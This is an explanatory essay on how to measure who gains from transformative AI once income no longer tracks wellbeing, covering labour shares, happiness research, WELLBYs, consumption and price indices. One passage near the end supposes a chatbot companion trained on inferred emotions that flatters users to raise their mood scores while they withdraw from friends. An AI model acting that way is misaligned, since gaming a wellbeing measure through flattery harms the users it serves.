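# Measuring who benefits from advanced AI when income no longer tracks wellbeing

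## Why might income stop showing who benefits from AI?

Economists usually use income to measure who gains from economic change. They call a household better off when its income has grown faster than prices, and a country more equal when the incomes of its poor have moved closer to those of its rich. If advanced AI came to do most of the work that people now do for pay, a person's income might be a poor measure of how well they live, how secure they are, or how much say they have in how the AI is run.

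Economists call this prospect transformative AI, meaning AI that can do nearly all economically valuable work, with effects on the scale of the industrial revolution. The term goes back to Holden Karnofsky, who wrote about it in 2016 for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. *The Economics of Transformative AI*, a 2024 draft research agenda by the economists Brynjolfsson, Korinek and Agrawal, keeps his emphasis on the scale and speed of the change. A related term, artificial general intelligence (AGI), refers to the technology itself, AI that can do any intellectual task a person can do. AGI would be transformative only if firms and governments used it widely, so AGI could arrive some time before transformative AI.

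### The standard measures

Disposable income is the money a household receives in a year, including cash transfers, minus taxes. A household that earns $50,000, pays $9,000 in tax and receives $2,000 in child benefit has a disposable income of $43,000. The US Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA), which compiles the national accounts, uses a slightly wider definition that also counts the medical care that public insurance pays for.

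Real income is money income divided by a price index, a number that tracks the cost of a typical basket of purchases. In September 2026, Americans' disposable income rose 0.3% in dollars while prices rose 0.5%, so real disposable income fell 0.2%, according to BEA's *Personal Income and Outlays, October 2026* (2026).

The labour share is the part of national income that goes to workers as pay and benefits, and the capital share is the part that goes to the owners of assets. If an economy produces $100 of income and pays $60 of it to workers, its labour share is 60% and its capital share is 40%. Neither share measures inequality between people, because a large capital share is compatible with equality if everybody owns some of the capital.

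The Gini coefficient measures inequality between people on a scale from 0 (all equal) to 1 (one holder has everything). It equals the average income gap when each household is compared with all households, including itself, divided by twice the average income. Four households with $10,000, $20,000, $30,000 and $40,000 have a Gini of 0.25. If the richest household's income rises to $140,000 and the others' incomes stay the same, the Gini doubles to 0.5, although nobody has become poorer.

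### Why income has worked as a stand-in

Income has been a useful stand-in for benefit because most people live on wages and money buys most of what they need. BEA's *Personal Income and Outlays, January 2026* (2026) reports that US households spent about 92% of their disposable income, or $21.5 trillion of $23.5 trillion at an annual rate, so their income was close to the value of what they bought. Richer people also report higher life satisfaction on average, though the relationship is loose.

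Wages have also indicated more than income. A person on a good wage usually has something to do all day, some standing among other people, and an employer who would lose by letting them go. *The Economics of Transformative AI* (Korinek, 2024), which summarises Korinek's own research, distinguishes three functions of labour: it is the bottleneck in production, the main source of income for most people, and the main use of time for people of working age. As long as these go together, pay roughly indicates all of them.

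The bottleneck is the part that machines threaten. Korinek (2024), in *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI*, sets out the history in three production functions, which are formulas for how output *Y* depends on the inputs to production. In agrarian economies

*Y* = *A F*(*T*, *L*),

where *A* is technology, *T* is land and *L* is labour. Land was fixed, and population grew until an extra worker produced only enough to survive on. In industrial economies

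*Y* = *A F*(*K*, *L*),

where *K* is capital such as factories and machinery. Capital could multiply much faster than the number of workers, so workers became the scarce input, and output and their average pay both grew about twentyfold in the advanced countries. With AGI, and robots to match, the formula becomes

*Y* = *A F*(*K*, *L* + *M*),

where *M* stands for machines that do whatever a worker does.

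Adding human work (*L*) and machine work (*M*) together treats them as interchangeable. An employer who can get an hour of the same work from a machine for $3 will not pay a person $25 for it, so the wage falls to the machine's cost. The labour share shrinks for a separate reason. People and machines earn the same for each unit of work, so people receive the fraction *L*/(*L* + *M*) of everything the economy pays for work. That fraction is a half with one machine worker for every human and one hundredth with 99, even if the wage has not fallen.

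The model assumes perfect substitution, and customers who insist on a human nurse or a human judge would be an exception. But such exceptions may not stop labour's share of income from falling. In a chapter for a National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER) volume, Pascual Restrepo separates work that is essential to growth from work that is merely accessory. According to the summary of his result by Agrawal, Brynjolfsson and Korinek in *Introduction for “The Economics of Transformative AI”*, pay may converge on the cost of the computing power needed to replicate a worker, and labour's share of income approaches zero even where people keep some economic role. In simulations that Korinek ran with Donghyun Suh, output grows more than tenfold over twenty years if transformative AI arrives, and total labour income rises for a while before it collapses. Rising pay in the early years would therefore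 not be evidence against a later fall.

### Four ways the link could break

Income is a misleading measure when people gain or lose something other than money received during the year. If wages collapsed and nothing else changed, income statistics would still record the loss accurately. But transformative AI could widen the gap between people's income and what they gain or lose in at least four ways.

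Important goods might become free or very cheap. Suppose a family with $40,000 a year spends $5,000 of it on tutoring, legal help and medical advice, and an AI system then supplies all of these free and equally well. The family's disposable income is still $40,000, but it has everything it had before and $5,000 left over. An ideal price index would count this as higher real income, but actual indexes handle goods with no price badly. Coyle and Poquiz argue in the NBER volume that statisticians who rely on accounts designed for an industrial economy overlook zero-priced digital goods and quality improvements in personalised services. Income can also overstate a family's gains. Korinek argues that computers, robots and human labour may fall in relative price while energy, food and housing rise, because the supply of land and raw materials cannot grow as the supply of machines can. A family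 that spends most of its money on rent would then gain little from free legal advice.

Gains from AI might take the form of higher asset values, which aren't counted as income. If someone's $1 million of shares rises by 30% and the company pays no dividend, they are $300,000 richer but have no income from the shares. BEA counts interest and dividends in personal income, but not increases in the price of shares or houses. With AI the omission could be large, because investors buy shares before the profits arrive. Korinek treats a run-up in the share prices of companies that make or use AI as one sign that AGI is approaching. The Haig-Simons definition of income would include these gains, since it adds the year's change in a person's wealth to their consumption. But applying it requires valuing everyone's assets every year, which already amounts to measuring ownership.

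People might lose the purpose and standing that work gives them, and income statistics would not show it. If a bookkeeper loses her $45,000 job to a machine and the government replaces her whole salary, her recorded income stays the same. Korinek argues that governments have no reason to step in if the meaning of work is a purely private good, because people who value it can go on working for little or no pay. If work also sustains social ties and political stability, or if people underrate what it does for them, there may be a case for encouraging it, though he thinks other institutions might provide the same benefits more efficiently. Betsey Stevenson, an economist at the University of Michigan, is more hopeful. She compares the prospect with the experience of women who found purpose beyond housework once machines had taken over much of it. The parallel is imperfect because many of those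 women found their new purpose in paid jobs, which would be disappearing this time.

Finally, a person's income might depend on the continued goodwill of whoever controls the machines. Workers can strike or leave if an employer needs them, but people who live on payments from the owners of automated industry, or from a state that those owners finance, have no labour to withhold. If two people each receive $40,000 this year, one from assets she owns and the other from a grant that a company may cancel in January, their disposable incomes are the same even though the second person's income is less secure.

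Pensioners already live on transfers, mostly safely, because laws and votes protect them, but the size of a pension doesn't measure how strong that protection is. Korinek worries that the protection could weaken as rising inequality erodes democracy and a weaker democracy permits more inequality. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig argue in their chapter of the NBER volume that AI could also lead to this dependence by making central planning more efficient than dispersed markets. In that case, Agrawal and colleagues write, control of AI systems becomes the central question of political economy.

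Income alone would understate how much AI benefits people who get free goods or own shares that are rising in value, and overstate how much it benefits people who have lost their occupation or bargaining power, so no single correction to the income figures could fix both errors.

### A hypothesis about the future

All of this describes what could happen if transformative AI arrives, not conditions in 2026. A statement organised by Brynjolfsson, Agrawal, Korinek and others, which Forbes (2026) reported on in July, says only that AI "may become radically more powerful" within ten years and that this "could" transform the economy. The NBER chapters are more hypothetical. Agrawal and colleagues asked the contributors to assume that the technology exists, so they work out its consequences without estimating how likely it is. One contributor, Ben Jones, gives reasons to expect slower change even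 with unlimited machine intelligence: physical experiments take time, regulators have to approve new technologies, and people have to adopt them.

Households still get most of their income from work. The BEA figures below are for the United States in January 2026, at annual rates, and the percentages are calculated from them.

| Source of personal income | Billions of dollars | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
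| Pay and benefits of employees | 16,144.5 | 60.5% |
| Income of business proprietors | 2,115.8 | 7.9% |
| Rent | 1,111.3 | 4.2% |
| Interest and dividends | 4,305.4 | 16.1% |
| Transfers, such as public pensions and health insurance | 5,109.8 | 19.1% |
| Less: social insurance contributions | −2,087.9 | −7.8% |
| Total personal income | 26,698.9 | 100% |

Employees' pay and benefits make up 68% of household income, excluding transfers and contributions. Adding proprietors' income, part of which pays for their own labour, raises the share to 77%.

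Labour's share is smaller when measured against the whole economy, and it is falling. Employee compensation was 49.6% of US gross domestic income in the third quarter of 2026, according to International Business Times' *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* (2026), and the country is on course for its first year below half since records began in 1929. The figure is lower than the 60.5% in the table partly because gross domestic income includes profits that companies keep. Those profits can raise the value of a company's shares without becoming household income. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026) instead compares compensation with the output of nonfarm business, and puts the share at 52.7% in the third quarter, the lowest since the series began in 1947.

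Labor's share of income can fall without pay falling, and International Business Times attributes the decline to profits that have grown faster than compensation. The decline also began long before modern AI. Indeed Hiring Lab (2026), the research arm of the job site Indeed, puts the nonfarm share at 65% in the early 1950s. For both reasons, these numbers should not be read as the first stage of the collapse in Korinek's simulations. In an August note, Indeed Hiring Lab (2026) offered early effects of AI as one possible explanation for the recent rise in output per hour, alongside efficiency gains and a better allocation of resources.

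### What could take income's place

Economists who take the prospect of transformative AI seriously already treat income as one part of how people benefit. *A Research Agenda for the Economics of Transformative AI* (Brynjolfsson, Korinek and Agrawal, 2025) names nine "grand challenges", with separate entries for income distribution, decision-making power and wellbeing. Separate entries would be redundant if income tracked power and wellbeing. The draft that preceded this NBER version proposed measuring distribution with the labour and capital shares and the Gini coefficient. Its list of indicators also includes market concentration, which bears on power, but nothing for wellbeing, even though Brynjolfsson and colleagues describe social welfare as the final objective and count health, happiness and meaning as parts of it.

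Six measures might replace income, fully or partly. Reported wellbeing is how people say they feel, or how satisfied they say they are with their lives, in surveys. Consumption access is the goods and services a person can actually use, whether paid for, free or publicly provided. Access to AI is narrower and covers only whether someone can use capable AI systems, and how much. An ownership share is the part of a stock of assets, such as data centres or the shares of an AI company, that a person or body owns. A governance share measures control separately, as a person's or body's share of the power to decide how those assets are used. Capabilities, as the economist Amartya Sen used the word, are real opportunities to be or do something one has reason to value, such as being healthy or taking part in public life.

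## How closely does income track wellbeing today?

To test whether income tracks wellbeing, economists need a measure of wellbeing that doesn't depend on income, and they usually get one from surveys. Interviewers for the Gallup World Poll ask people to place themselves on an imagined ladder from 0, the worst possible life for them, to 10, the best. In other surveys, people rate how satisfied they are with their lives as a whole. Questions about mood, such as how often someone felt happy in the last 24 hours, measure something more fleeting. As Easterlin and O'Connor (2025) explain in *The Easterlin Paradox*, economists generally prefer judgements of a whole life, which also follow income more closely than mood does.

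### Easterlin's paradox

Richard Easterlin, the first economist to study survey answers about happiness, reported in 1974 that richer Americans were happier than poorer ones, but that Americans as a whole had not become lastingly happier as the country grew richer. Economists call this the Easterlin paradox. In its current version, which covers many countries, people with higher incomes are happier at any one time, and so are countries with higher gross domestic product (GDP) per head, but the countries that grow fastest over the long run do not see larger gains in happiness.

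Easterlin's main explanation is social comparison. If a nurse's pay rises from $40,000 to $50,000 while her colleagues' pay stays the same, she moves ahead of them. If they all get the same raise, her relative position doesn't change, and on this account neither does her satisfaction. If he is right, equal payments to everyone from AI profits would do little for reported wellbeing in the long run.

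The paradox concerns trends over decades. In the short run, happiness can follow the economy. American happiness fell to its lowest recorded level in the recession of 2007–2009 and improved with the recovery. To separate the long-term trend from these swings, Easterlin and O'Connor fit a trend line to each country's happiness scores and check whether countries with faster average economic growth over the same years have steeper happiness trends.

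### The case for a logarithm

Betsey Stevenson and Justin Wolfers disputed the paradox. Stevenson and Wolfers (2008), in *Economic Growth and Subjective Well-Being*, argued that earlier researchers had too little data to find a link over time and had mistaken this for proof that no link exists. They found that wellbeing rises with the logarithm of income, and by a similar amount whether they compared people within a country, countries with each other, or one country at different dates. In symbols,

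*W* = *a* + *b* ln(*Y*),

where *W* is reported wellbeing, *Y* is income, and *b* is the strength of the link. Doubling *Y* adds *b* × 0.69 to *W* whatever the starting point. With *b* at 0.4, moving from $10,000 to $20,000 adds 0.28 points on the ladder, and so does moving from $100,000 to $200,000. An extra $10,000 therefore adds 0.28 points for the poorer person and only 0.04 for the richer one.

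Stevenson and Wolfers (2013), in *Subjective Well-Being and Income*, found a correlation of 0.79 between ladder scores and log GDP per head across 155 countries. The slope was steeper above $15,000 per head than below it, contrary to some economists' claim that the link disappears past about that level. Matthew Killingsworth's *Experienced well-being rises with income* (2021) used 1.7 million reports from 33,391 employed American adults, who recorded how they felt during their day. Their mood and life satisfaction both rose steadily with log income, including above $75,000, where earlier work had placed a plateau.

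The largest recent test is *The Easterlin Paradox at 50* (Oparina, Clark and Layard, 2026), which uses Gallup interviews with 1.5 million people in 158 countries between 2009 and 2019. The table converts some of its estimates into the gain in wellbeing associated with a doubling of income. The ranges are approximate 95% confidence intervals, calculated from the paper's standard errors.

| Comparison | Gain from a doubling (ladder points) | Range |
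|---|---|---|
| People worldwide, no adjustments | 0.39 | 0.32 to 0.47 |
| People in the same country and year, adjusted for age, sex, health, education, marriage and unemployment | 0.28 | 0.25 to 0.30 |
| Countries, no adjustments | 0.52 | 0.47 to 0.57 |
| Low-income countries over time, adjusted for population and social conditions | 0.75 | 0.14 to 1.37 |
| High-income countries over time, adjusted in the same way | 0.19 | −0.42 to 0.79 |

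For rich countries over time, the range includes zero, as Easterlin would expect, but it also includes 0.52, the difference between one country and another with half its income. Oparina and colleagues acknowledge this imprecision. Eleven years of data on 28 rich countries are not enough to decide between the two views.

The camps also disagree less about the size of the link than they seem to. O'Connor (2026) defends the paradox in *The Easterlin Paradox* by noting that, even on the largest estimate, an extra percentage point of growth every year would take about a century to raise average happiness by one point. But an extra 1% a year for a century multiplies income by only 2.7, and in comparisons between countries, an income 2.7 times as high goes with about 0.75 points more happiness. The largest estimate of the link over time is therefore at least as big as the link between countries.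 The better argument for the paradox is that other estimates are much nearer zero. In one of the two main datasets, the link disappears after Easterlin and O'Connor remove the former communist countries whose surveys began too late to cover the collapse of the early 1990s and so recorded only the recovery.

If the link is logarithmic, income still tracks wellbeing, but average income is the wrong summary because a dollar adds less the richer its recipient is. Some of the criticism of income as a measure is therefore criticism of using its average. Suppose ten households have $50,000 each and AI multiplies their combined income by ten, roughly the growth in Korinek's simulations. If they share the gain equally, average wellbeing rises by about 0.92 points, taking *b* as 0.4. If one household takes all of it, the average rises by about 0.18. Average income is $500,000 in both cases, but an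 economist who averaged the logarithms of the ten incomes would see the difference.

### Countries and people

Income tracks the average wellbeing of countries far better than the wellbeing of individuals. In the data of Oparina and colleagues, log GDP per head accounts for 60% of the variation in countries' average scores, while log household income accounts for 14% of the variation among individuals. Some of the remaining 86% is noise, since people don't always answer questions about their wellbeing consistently. Even so, a household's income alone allows only a rough guess at how its members rate their lives.

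Institutions may also explain much of the link between income and wellbeing across countries. When Oparina and colleagues control for social support, healthy life expectancy, freedom to make life choices, generosity and perceived corruption, the coefficient on log GDP among high-income countries falls from 1.14 to 0.22 and is no longer statistically significant. Income may have paid for some of these conditions, or the conditions may have made the countries rich, and we can't tell which from the Gallup data. If it was mostly the conditions that made the countries rich, a government that grew rich on AI revenue without building such institutions should not expect its citizens to be as satisfied with their lives as Danes are.

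### Meaning and purpose

Income tracks life satisfaction better than it tracks another part of wellbeing, the sense that one's life has a purpose. Stevenson's *What Is There to Fear in a Post AGI World* uses Gallup data from 132 nations. People in poor nations were more likely than people in rich ones to say their lives had an important purpose or meaning, the reverse of the pattern for life satisfaction. Average income had little relation to whether people had felt bored, done something interesting or felt proud of something the day before.

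Marinescu, in *Comments on Betsey Stevenson's article*, takes the pattern as a sign that higher incomes undermine meaning, while granting that a correlation can't prove it. But the psychologists Shigehiro Oishi and Ed Diener, whose work Stevenson draws on, found that the negative relationship disappeared once they accounted for how religious each country is. Their result fits better with Stevenson's narrower conclusion that income by itself does very little for meaning.

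Her evidence from Japan avoids comparisons between cultures. In 2024 the Japanese government began asking people to rate from 0 to 10 how much *ikigai* they feel, a word for what makes life worth living. Higher earners reported somewhat more of it, but income was much more closely related to life satisfaction. People with little ikigai were much more likely to take no part in volunteering and community activities. This may be because volunteering gives people purpose or because people with a purpose volunteer more.

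The Global Flourishing Study, a survey of about 200,000 people in 22 countries, also ranks countries in a different order than income does. In the first results, which Tyler VanderWeele and colleagues published in 2025, Indonesia came first and Japan last on a combined score for happiness, health, meaning, character and relationships. Differences in translation and answering habits between countries can distort such rankings, a problem Stevenson and Wolfers raise for all comparisons of this kind.

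Income and satisfaction have sometimes moved in opposite directions within a country too. Marinescu notes that women's reported life satisfaction fell over several decades while their economic position improved. She suspects the cause was new norms that expected women to have both a successful career and a successful family. Stevenson adds that the share of Americans who call themselves "not too happy" has grown since the early 1990s, and that daily time with friends fell from 60 minutes in 2003 to 20 in 2020. She thinks higher income can still improve wellbeing during these trends, with loneliness doing more harm than the income does good.

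### Money without a job

These comparisons are all correlations, and healthy, cheerful people may earn more because they are healthy and cheerful. If so, giving someone else the same income would not make them equally satisfied. Following the same people as their incomes change removes some of this problem. Oparina and colleagues did this with surveys from Britain, Australia and Germany, and found that the link between income and wellbeing was a quarter to a half as large as in ordinary comparisons of the same data. Errors in reported income may explain some of the difference, because they distort measured changes in income more than measured levels.

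Lotteries come closer to an experiment because chance decides who gets the money. In a 2020 study, Erik Lindqvist, Robert Östling and David Cesarini surveyed Swedish lottery players five to 22 years after the draw. Winners of large prizes were more satisfied with their lives than matched players, and the difference showed no sign of fading, although the effects on mood and mental health were smaller. Oparina and colleagues find that the size of the effect is very close to what their simple worldwide comparison predicts, about 0.4 points for a doubling of income.

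Guaranteed-income trials have been less encouraging. In the one Marinescu cites, Sarah Miller and colleagues (2024) followed 1,000 low-income Americans who received $1,000 a month for three years and compared them with a group who received $50 a month. Stress and mental health improved at first, but the gains faded. The two results may be compatible, because a large prize is permanent wealth while the monthly payments had a known end. The Swedish winners also gained least on the outcomes most similar to stress and mental health.

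Neither the lottery studies nor the trials test the effect of social comparison. Lottery winners and people chosen for a trial become richer relative to their neighbours, whereas a universal basic income (UBI) funded by AI would go to the neighbours too. The lottery results show that unearned money can raise life satisfaction, which matters for any plan to replace wages with transfers, but they may overstate the effect of paying everyone.

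### Losing work while keeping the income

The bookkeeper in the previous section lost her job to a machine and received her whole salary from the government. The closest comparison in the survey data is between unemployed people and others with the same household income. In the worldwide sample of Oparina and colleagues, the unemployed score 0.45 points lower after adjustments for income, health, education and marriage. The income coefficient in the same calculation is 0.40, so a household would need roughly three times its income to make up the difference. If unemployment causes this gap, a government that replaced wages exactly would leave most of it in place.

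Unemployment may not cause all of the unhappiness seen among unemployed people. Unhappy people may find it harder to get or keep a job. Unemployed people today also want work and live among people who have it, and their loss of standing could be much smaller in a society where few people worked. Retirees are a useful comparison because they are out of work without having failed at anything. Research that Stevenson cites found that lower-income workers gain a sense of purpose when they retire.

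Marinescu also cites evidence that job loss raises mortality and infers that being without a job harms people. This is weaker evidence that joblessness itself does harm, because laid-off workers usually earn less for years afterwards, as she notes, and the lost income could account for some of the deaths. She also draws on the philosopher John Danaher, who argues that if machines do everything that matters, people lose the connection between what they do and what happens in the world, and with it much of their sense of achievement. Cash transfers don't restore that directly, though voluntary work or raising children might.

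### Reported wellbeing as the measure

If income misses meaning and the value of work, one alternative is to judge who benefits from AI by people's survey answers. *Is It Possible to Raise National Happiness?* (Prati and Senik, 2026) reports that 85% of OECD countries with a national wellbeing framework already include life satisfaction in it, and that the British Treasury encourages officials to weigh costs and benefits by their effect on life satisfaction. The usual unit is the wellbeing-year, or WELLBY, which is one point of life satisfaction on a 0-to-10 scale for one person for one year. A free AI tutor that raised the satisfaction of 1,000 people by 0.2 points for three years would produce 600 WELLBYs.

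Adding WELLBYs together assumes that the step from 3 to 4 is worth as much as the step from 7 to 8. The evidence for this assumption is fairly good. In experiments that Prati and Senik review, people who had to place something on a scale tended to divide the range into equal parts without being told to. For example, people who were asked at what ages an adult is young, somewhat young, middle-aged, somewhat old or old split adult life into intervals of about 15 years.

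It is harder to know whether a 7 means the same thing ten years later. People whose lives improve might still answer 7 for either of two reasons, which look identical in the survey answers. They might get used to the improvement and feel no better for it (adaptation), or they might feel better but still answer 7 because their idea of the best possible life has moved up (rescaling).

Prati and Senik use people's memories to try to correct for rescaling. In 1959 Americans placed themselves at 6.58 on average. In 1964 interviewers asked where people had stood five years earlier, and the average answer was 5.92. Prati and Senik attribute 0.12 of the difference to faulty memory, which they estimated by asking Americans to recall a score from two weeks before. They treat the other 0.54 as a change in the scale, so a life rated 6.58 in 1959 would have been rated about 6.04 by the standards of 1964.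 When they link such corrections up to 2008, American wellbeing rises broadly in line with GDP and the Easterlin paradox disappears.

The result depends heavily on the memory estimate. If people remember five years ago as worse than it felt by much more than 0.12, the corrected series will rise even when nothing has improved. Prati and Senik support their assumption with a test in which people misremembered their income from two years ago no more, on average, than their income from one year ago. But people may misremember feelings differently from income. Prati and Senik also accept that no study has definitively separated rescaling from adaptation. In the online discussion *Shifts in subjective well being scales*, a defender of the ordinary scores cites a German study in which people looked at nine drawings and chose the curve that best matched the course of their life satisfaction. Their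 choices agreed well with what they had reported at the time, which would be surprising if they had been changing the scale.

If people still use the life satisfaction scale in the same way, the flat American trend is real and Easterlin was right about the United States. If their standards have shifted, raw scores can hide very large changes in wellbeing. Ukrainians reported about the same life satisfaction in 2023 as in 2018, despite the Russian invasion, and only Prati and Senik's corrected figures show a fall. A government that compared raw scores before and after transformative AI could overestimate or underestimate the change in wellbeing by as much. The risk is smaller when it compares people in the same year, for example in towns that received a free AI medical service early and towns still waiting for it, because a shift in standards would probably affect both groups.

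Adaptation to bad conditions creates a different problem that no statistical correction can remove. Someone who has grown used to illness, or to depending on a company's goodwill, may be sincerely satisfied with a life that has got worse in other respects. This is one reason Sen preferred to measure capabilities. Defenders of the surveys can reply that adaptation is often incomplete. Disabled people adapt only partly, and Easterlin himself thought people adapt less to changes in health and family life than in income. O'Connor adds that happiness rose over long periods in most of the countries with enough data, which could not have happened if people always adapted fully.

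Companies could also learn to raise a wellbeing score without improving users' lives. The Gradient's *We Need Positive Visions for AI Grounded in Wellbeing* argues that developers should judge AI by its effect on people's lives. It notes that companies that measured clicks and engagement built products that were very good at keeping people hooked, and it warns against confusing a measurement of wellbeing with wellbeing itself. It also suggests that language models could infer users' emotions from their messages. If a company trained a chatbot companion on such inferences, flattery might work as well as real help, and a user's mood could improve every evening while she stopped seeing her friends.

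A product is most likely to distort its users' wellbeing scores when the company that sells it also collects them. An independent survey that asked users about their lives as a whole, months later and without mentioning the product, would be harder to influence. Researchers can also check the answers against other evidence. Stevenson and Wolfers note that people who report high wellbeing sleep better, smile more, and seem happier to their friends. Researchers would have reason to be suspicious of an AI companion that raised reported wellbeing without changing any of these.

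### How much of the premise holds

Income still tracks wellbeing in 2026. Richer people are more satisfied with their lives in every group of countries that Oparina and colleagues examined, and researchers have found no income above which satisfaction stops rising. Evidence from the Swedish lottery suggests that money itself causes part of the difference. However, income is only a loose guide to an individual's satisfaction, and it is very weakly related to how meaningful people find their lives. It is also unclear whether further growth makes people in rich countries more satisfied.

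Better evidence supports the narrower claim that income tracks wellbeing less well once it is separated from work. The most direct evidence is the 0.45-point gap between unemployed people and others on the same income. But that gap and nearly all the other estimates come from societies where most adults who want a job have one, so they can't show how satisfied people would be if almost everyone lived on transfers or dividends.

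## Can consumption show who benefits?

Survey answers about wellbeing depend on how people use a scale from 0 to 10. Measuring consumption (the food, housing, transport and services people use) avoids this problem and comes closer than income to what people want money for. According to *Consumption and Income Inequality since the 1960s* (Meyer, 2018), economists generally prefer consumption to income as a measure of wellbeing, although public debate about inequality relies almost entirely on income data.

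One reason is that income swings more than living standards do. A shop owner who earns $90,000 in a good year and $10,000 in a bad one may spend about $50,000 in both, saving in the first year and drawing on her savings in the second. Income statistics would count her as well-off one year and poor the next. Most people plan their spending around what they expect to have over many years, so their consumption reflects their lifetime resources better than one year's income does.

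Who appears to have gained can depend on whether researchers measure income or consumption. Meyer and Sullivan (2023), in *Consumption and Income Inequality in the United States since the 1960s*, found that US income inequality rose over five decades while consumption inequality rose only a little. The working-paper version, *Consumption and Income Inequality in the U.S. Since the 1960s*, argues that the consumption figures are more trustworthy because surveys measure very low and very high incomes badly, and because income leaves out what people buy with borrowed money or get from houses and cars they already own. Other widely cited studies had concluded that consumption inequality rose at least as much as income inequality, so the result depends on which kinds of spending researchers think households report accurately.

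### Spending is not consumption

Expenditure is what a household pays during a period, and consumption is what it uses. Someone who buys a $30,000 car and drives it for ten years spends the full $30,000 in the first year but consumes roughly $3,000 worth of car every year. A family that owns its home pays no rent, so statisticians estimate what the home would cost to rent and count that as consumption.

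Garner and Safir (2021) presented the Bureau of Labor Statistics' plan for a comprehensive measure of consumption. The measure combines spending for a household's own use, the flow of services from things the household owns, benefits in kind, and home production such as cooking and childcare. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) uses the term "actual final consumption" for household consumption spending plus the services that governments provide in kind.

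Consumption is hardest to measure for services without a market price, and AI could make these services a larger share of consumption. If statisticians value a public tutoring service at what it costs to run, and AI cuts that cost by 90%, the measured consumption of every pupil's family falls even though the pupils get the same lessons. A free chatbot doesn't appear in household spending.

### The same prices, opposite results

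Lower prices let a household consume more only if it buys the things that got cheaper. Suppose the price of AI-made goods and services falls 90% while the price of housing doubles, and two households each still have $50,000 to spend.

| | First household | Second household |
|---|---|---|
| Old spending on AI-made goods | $30,000 (60%) | $10,000 (20%) |
| Old spending on housing | $20,000 (40%) | $40,000 (80%) |
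| New cost of the same AI-made goods | $3,000 | $1,000 |
| New cost of the same housing | $40,000 | $80,000 |
| New cost of the whole basket | $43,000 | $81,000 |
| Change | −14% | +62% |

The first household can buy everything it had before and keep $7,000, while the second would need another $31,000 to buy what it had before. A single price index for the two would show a 24% rise, which is wrong for both, and their money incomes would show no change.

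These figures assume that neither household changes what it buys. In practice, the second household might move somewhere smaller and use far more of the cheap goods. If both households kept spending the same share of their money on each good, and were as willing to swap one good for the other as that implies, the cost of living as well as before would fall 67% for the first and rise 10% for the second. The second household's loss would be much smaller, but it would have to give up half its housing, which a family of five in two bedrooms can't do, however cheap its software is. A family that owns its home outright would avoid the loss because it doesn't have to pay the higher price to stay there.

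Actual differences in inflation between income groups are smaller, but they accumulate over time. Jaravel (2024), in *Distributional Consumer Price Indices*, combined official US price data with the spending patterns of each income group. Between 2002 and 2019, the income gap between the richest and poorest fifths of households grew by 15.6% when all incomes were adjusted for the same inflation rate, and by 22.6% when each group's income was adjusted for its own. Rent was one of five product categories that together accounted for over 60% of the difference in inflation. The Bureau of Labor Statistics also finds that housing inflation was higher for the poorest fifth, at 3.05% a year, than for the richest, at 2.72%.

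Inflation doesn't always hit the poorest hardest. Jaravel estimates that from May 2020 to May 2022 prices rose 14.5% for the middle class, compared with 13% for households at the bottom and 14% for those at the top, because middle-class households spent more of their money on petrol and vehicles. But Luduvice, Truss-Williams and Walker (2025), in *Did Inflation Affect Households Differently?*, found that inflation for the poorest fifth was 0.25 to 0.50 percentage points above the headline rate from late 2022 to the first half of 2024. Bank of America Institute's *Inside consumers' wallets* (2025) reports that the gap between lower- and higher-income households had narrowed but not closed by December 2025.

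All the official indices for income groups probably miss part of the gap. Researchers at the Bureau of Labor Statistics give each group its own spending weights but use the same shops, products and prices for everyone (*R-CPI-I and R-C-CPI-I Homepage*). Their indices therefore reflect that poor households spend a larger share of their budget on food, but not that they buy the cheapest pasta. *Measuring cost of living inequality during an inflation surge* (Chen, Levell and O'Connell, 2025) captures these product choices because it uses data from 19,030 British households who scanned the barcodes of the groceries and household goods they brought home.

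Over nine quarters from the third quarter of 2021, the cheapest groceries in each category rose 34.2% in price and the most expensive rose 18.3%. The tenth of households that spent least faced 7.4 percentage points more grocery inflation than the tenth that spent most. Differences in inflation within product categories explained the whole gap, and official price indices for household groups don't capture them. Groceries are only part of a budget, so the gap in overall living costs may have been different. Still, an AI boom that lowered the price of premium services but not basic ones could widen the gap in living standards in a way that even official figures for each group would not show.

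### New goods in the accounts

Price indices work tolerably well for goods that exist throughout the period. New goods are harder, as the economist Philip Trammell shows in a long essay on what real GDP measures. Trammell (2026), in *GDP and prosperity across technology paths*, starts from the definition of growth in real consumption,

*g* = *s*₁*g*₁ + *s*₂*g*₂ + … + *s*ₙ*g*ₙ,

where *g*₁ is the growth in the quantity of the first good and *s*₁ is its share of all spending. When people use 3% more of something that makes up a tenth of their spending, for example, real consumption grows by 0.3%. A good that didn't exist last year has no growth rate for this year, so statisticians usually begin tracking it after it has appeared and miss the gain from its arrival. A free good has a spending share of zero, so the formula gives it no weight however much people use it.

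Consumer surplus is one way to count what the formula leaves out. It is the most a person would pay for a good minus what they do pay. Suppose a tenant would pay up to $300 for a lawyer's letter to her landlord, and a lawyer charges $200. Her surplus is $100. If an AI system instead writes an equally good letter for free, her spending falls by $200 and her surplus rises to $300.

The GDP-B programme (the B stands for benefits) tries to add such gains to the national accounts. Brynjolfsson (2025) argues that it matters most for free goods such as Wikipedia and new goods such as smartphones. Researchers value a good by asking people how much money they would need to give it up for a while. For a good that people already have, this sum, called willingness to accept, already allows for the price, because somebody who gives up a $20 subscription saves the $20 and will consider that when judging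 an offer. In *GDP-B*, Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues used experiments that gave participants a reason to answer honestly to value goods including Facebook and smartphone cameras.

In *What is Generative AI Worth?*, Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2026) applied the method to chatbots, but with hypothetical offers. They asked American users whether they would give up all AI tools, such as ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Copilot, for a month in exchange for a sum of money. Each person saw one offer, drawn at random from seven amounts between $1 and $500. The researchers fitted a curve to the share who accepted at each amount. The median value is the offer that half of users would accept, and the mean is the area, up to $500, under the matching curve for the share who would refuse.

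In March 2026 the mean valuation was $124.50 a month and the median was $11.48. In July 2025 the mean had been $98 and the median only two or three dollars (the paper gives both $2.27 and $3.39). Multiplying the March mean by 115 million adult users and twelve months gives a consumer surplus of $172 billion a year, up from $116 billion. The paper cites an estimate of $14.2 billion for worldwide consumer revenue from these tools in 2025. Nguyen's latest estimate of the surplus, from an online tracker also titled *What is generative AI worth?*, is $183 billion in July 2026, 58% more than a year earlier. Between March and July the growth came from new users, while the average user's valuation fell slightly.

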